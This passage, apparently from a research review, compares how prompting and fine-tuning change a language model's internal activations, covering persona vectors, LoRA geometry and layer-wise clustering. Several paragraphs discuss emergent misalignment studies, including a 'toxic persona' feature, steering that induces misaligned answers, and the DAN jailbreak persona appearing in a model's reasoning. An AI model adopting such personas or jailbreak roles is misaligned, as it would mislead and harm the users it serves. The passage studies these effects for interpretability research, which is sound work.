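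The same mismatch affects the most striking result, that the shared parts of the two methods were nearly orthogonal. On traits and transformations, the median cosine was at most 0.04 at any depth, about what two random directions would give. But the cosine compares the change LoRA adds at one layer with the change the prompt has accumulated up to that layer. If ten layers each added a change of the same size, all at right angles to one another, the last change would have a cosine of only 0.32 with their sum, even within a single method. The measured values are lower still, so the methods probably do differ, but a better standard for agreement than 1 would be the cosine between the change LoRA adds at a layer and LoRA's own accumulated change.

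Comparing the accumulated changes with each other gives a different result. Between 80% and 90% of the way through the layers, the cosine between the prompt's change and the change from LoRA's shared part reached 0.43 on traits and 0.53 on transformations. On the four ordinary tasks, the prompt's change and LoRA's were unrelated in the first tenth of the layers (cosine 0.00) but fairly similar in the last tenth (0.74).

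Some of this convergence is unavoidable because the last layers prepare the next token. Two models about to output the same word need similar hidden states there, however they arrived at it. A more informative test would check whether the two changes already agree in the middle layers, and whether examples of a different trait produce less agreement.

### Directions for character traits

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, provide the best-known evidence that prompts and training act on the same quantities. Like Bigelow and colleagues' steering vectors, they are differences between a model's average activations, in this case between answers that show a trait such as evil and answers that show the opposite.

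According to Marks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that system prompts, examples in a prompt and training data could all move a model along these vectors. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that training shifts a persona by conditioning, as a prompt does.

This can be true even if the overall changes are nearly orthogonal. Suppose the activations are three numbers, the first of which measures evil, and that a prompt changes them by (1, 3, 0) while training changes them by (1, 0, 3). Both raise evil by the same amount, but the cosine between the two changes is only 0.1. So Gröger and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the persona vector results, but it limits what those results can show, because in this example the trait accounts for only a tenth of the squared length of either change.

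The vectors come from activations over finished answers, so a model that is already writing something cruel will probably score high on evil whatever caused the cruelty. A measurement at the end of the prompt, before the first word of the answer, is better evidence of what the model has inferred.

If a prompt and a training run select among the same personas, those personas should exist before either is applied. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for four traits at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public checkpoints. They could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. Evil reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens, but humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

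Vectors from these early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, although their cosine to the vectors at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Two directions can therefore produce the same trait despite a low cosine, which is another reason to interpret low cosines cautiously. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also got somewhat different facets of a persona depending on how they elicited it, so any single "evil" direction partly reflects the method used to find it.

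Researchers studying emergent misalignment have identified such directions without choosing the trait in advance. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice in eight subjects, such as health and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activation increased most on 44 test prompts after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

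The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed misalignment. In pretraining text, it activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and the features activated on web documents about villains and domination.

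These results support the claim that fine-tuning can strengthen a persona the model already has. Prompts may also be able to elicit that persona. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for incorrect answers. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned characters such as DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which comes from prompts that users write to get around safety training. Vetter and colleagues likewise found that misalignment training amplified features related to jailbreak personas. Still, a direct test would need to put the insecure code or bad advice in a prompt and measure the same features.

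The method is also better at finding familiar concepts than new ones. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining text, so it was poorly suited to finding features that fine-tuning had created. Marks and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, which is that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. The steering results show that the toxic persona matters, but not that it accounts for everything that changed.

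A persona may also involve more than a direction. According to *Persona Perspectives* (2026), a one-sentence instruction to adopt a perspective changes how a model's representations of concepts relate to one another, so that "the Democratic Party", for example, can have different associations under different perspectives. In later layers, this change could still start with one added direction. Adding the same direction for every input would not by itself change those relations, but Gröger and colleagues point out that later layers combine it with a hidden state that depends on the input, so its effect can vary between inputs. Testing whether one direction is enough would require adding it without the instruction.

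### How the layers organise the same task

The directions discussed so far concern traits, but studies of ordinary classification show more of how the two methods handle individual questions. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) tested Llama and Mistral models on multiple-choice questions from 57 school and university subjects. They either gave the models five examples in the prompt or fine-tuned them with LoRA until accuracy was about the same, then looked for clusters in the hidden states at the last token.

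With examples in the prompt, the early layers grouped questions by subject. In Llama 3 8B, the match between clusters and subjects, scored from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), rose from below 0.27 without examples to 0.82 with five. Fine-tuning instead sharpened clusters in the later layers, which grouped questions by the letter of the answer. The subject clusters may depend heavily on the prompt's content, however, because five biology questions before a sixth make the subject obvious whether or not the model needs it to answer.

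*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task with no subject matter. The input is a pair of whole numbers below 100, and a straight line divides the pairs into two classes with the meaningless labels "Baz" and "Rud". Llama 3 8B received up to 200 examples of each class, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. Both methods used the same examples in the same order, so they were matched much more closely than in a comparison of four examples with 160.

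Prompting and fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on new pairs. But by the middle layers, the fine-tuned model's activations had collapsed into two opposite directions, one for each label, while the prompted model's activations still reflected the particular numbers. LoRA reduced the collapse, but the result was still much closer to full fine-tuning than to prompting.

The collapse does not necessarily contradict the idea that fine-tuning is a constant push, even though the shared part is zero if training moves one class by (1, 0) and the other by (−1, 0). "Baz" and "Rud" follow an arbitrary rule, as the lookup table does, and a single direction was less adequate for the lookup table too. The collapse also describes where the activations end up, not what training added to them, so a common push early on could still contribute. Applying Gröger and colleagues' split to the number task would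 show how much it contributes.

The errors in the number task are better evidence about inference than the geometry is. With few examples, the prompted model tended to draw the dividing line near the diagonal, as if the question were which number is larger. It also favoured rows and columns that contained numbers it had already seen. Fine-tuned models were also biased, but less strongly towards the diagonal. When the examples strictly alternated between the two labels, the prompted model ignored the numbers and gave the label that came next in the pattern. In Bayesian terms, the two methods behaved as if they had different priors over rules, though Confavreux and colleagues report only a correlation between these biases and the differences in activations.

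In-context learning may not be one process either. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) treated the hidden states of successive tokens as points on a path and measured the angle between each step and the next. A straighter path should make the next point easier to predict. They gave Gemma 2 27B long sequences of words produced by random walks on a hidden grid, where each word could be followed only by one of its neighbours. As the model learned the grid from its context, the path in its middle layers became straighter.

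In prompts with separate questions and answers, such as countries and their capitals, the path through the fixed text between question and answer became straighter with more examples, but the path through the answers did not. With riddles, the path through the answer became less straight. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different strategies for different kinds of context. They tested only one family of models. They also did not intervene on the geometry, so straightness may accompany a strategy without causing it. Even so, a result from four worked examples may not apply to a long conversation that gradually establishes a character. The biographical experiments use short questions and answers, so they are more like the capitals task than the grid task.

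Fine-tuning can also act at different places in the input. Zhao and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at chosen tokens with the original model's and checked whether the trained behaviour weakened. Behaviours that appeared only under a particular system prompt depended more on that prompt's tokens, while behaviours that had spread widely depended more on the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, which every conversation contains. These start-of-turn tokens are therefore a plausible location for a default persona. Biographical facts in a prompt could change the activations at the same tokens through attention, so the effects of prompting and fine-tuning could be compared there.

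### Whether a common end state is enough

Agreement in the last layers adds little to the claim that the models behave the same, because it mostly reflects that they are about to give the same answer. The strength of a behaviour also doesn't show how much has changed inside the network. Sturgeon and colleagues' emergently misaligned Llama gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time, yet its scores on the truth probe moved more than those of the persona-trained Llama, which took on its characters almost every time.

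The claim that in-context learning and fine-tuning solve the same inference problem concerns only how they weigh the evidence, so differences in their early computations don't count against it. The number task is evidence against the claim, because the two methods showed different biases when given the same examples. But the task's rules are unfamiliar, and the result might be different for a well-known persona.

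Researchers could use persona vectors of well-known characters to test whether in-context learning and fine-tuning perform the same inference. They could build a character's vector from ordinary text about him, so that it favours neither method. They could then present different sets of biographical facts in prompts or in training, and measure how far each set moves the activations along the vector at the start of the assistant's turn. If the inference is the same, the sets should rank in the same order under both methods.

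The "same mechanism" claim is wrong if it covers the whole computation, because the layers organise the number task so differently under the two routes. A narrower claim may still be true, that the two routes set the strength of one persona feature by different processes and later layers respond to that feature in the same way. Wang and colleagues did half of the necessary test when they subtracted the toxic persona. The other half would be to subtract it from a model that had become misaligned from examples in its prompt. If the narrower claim is true, that misalignment should disappear too.
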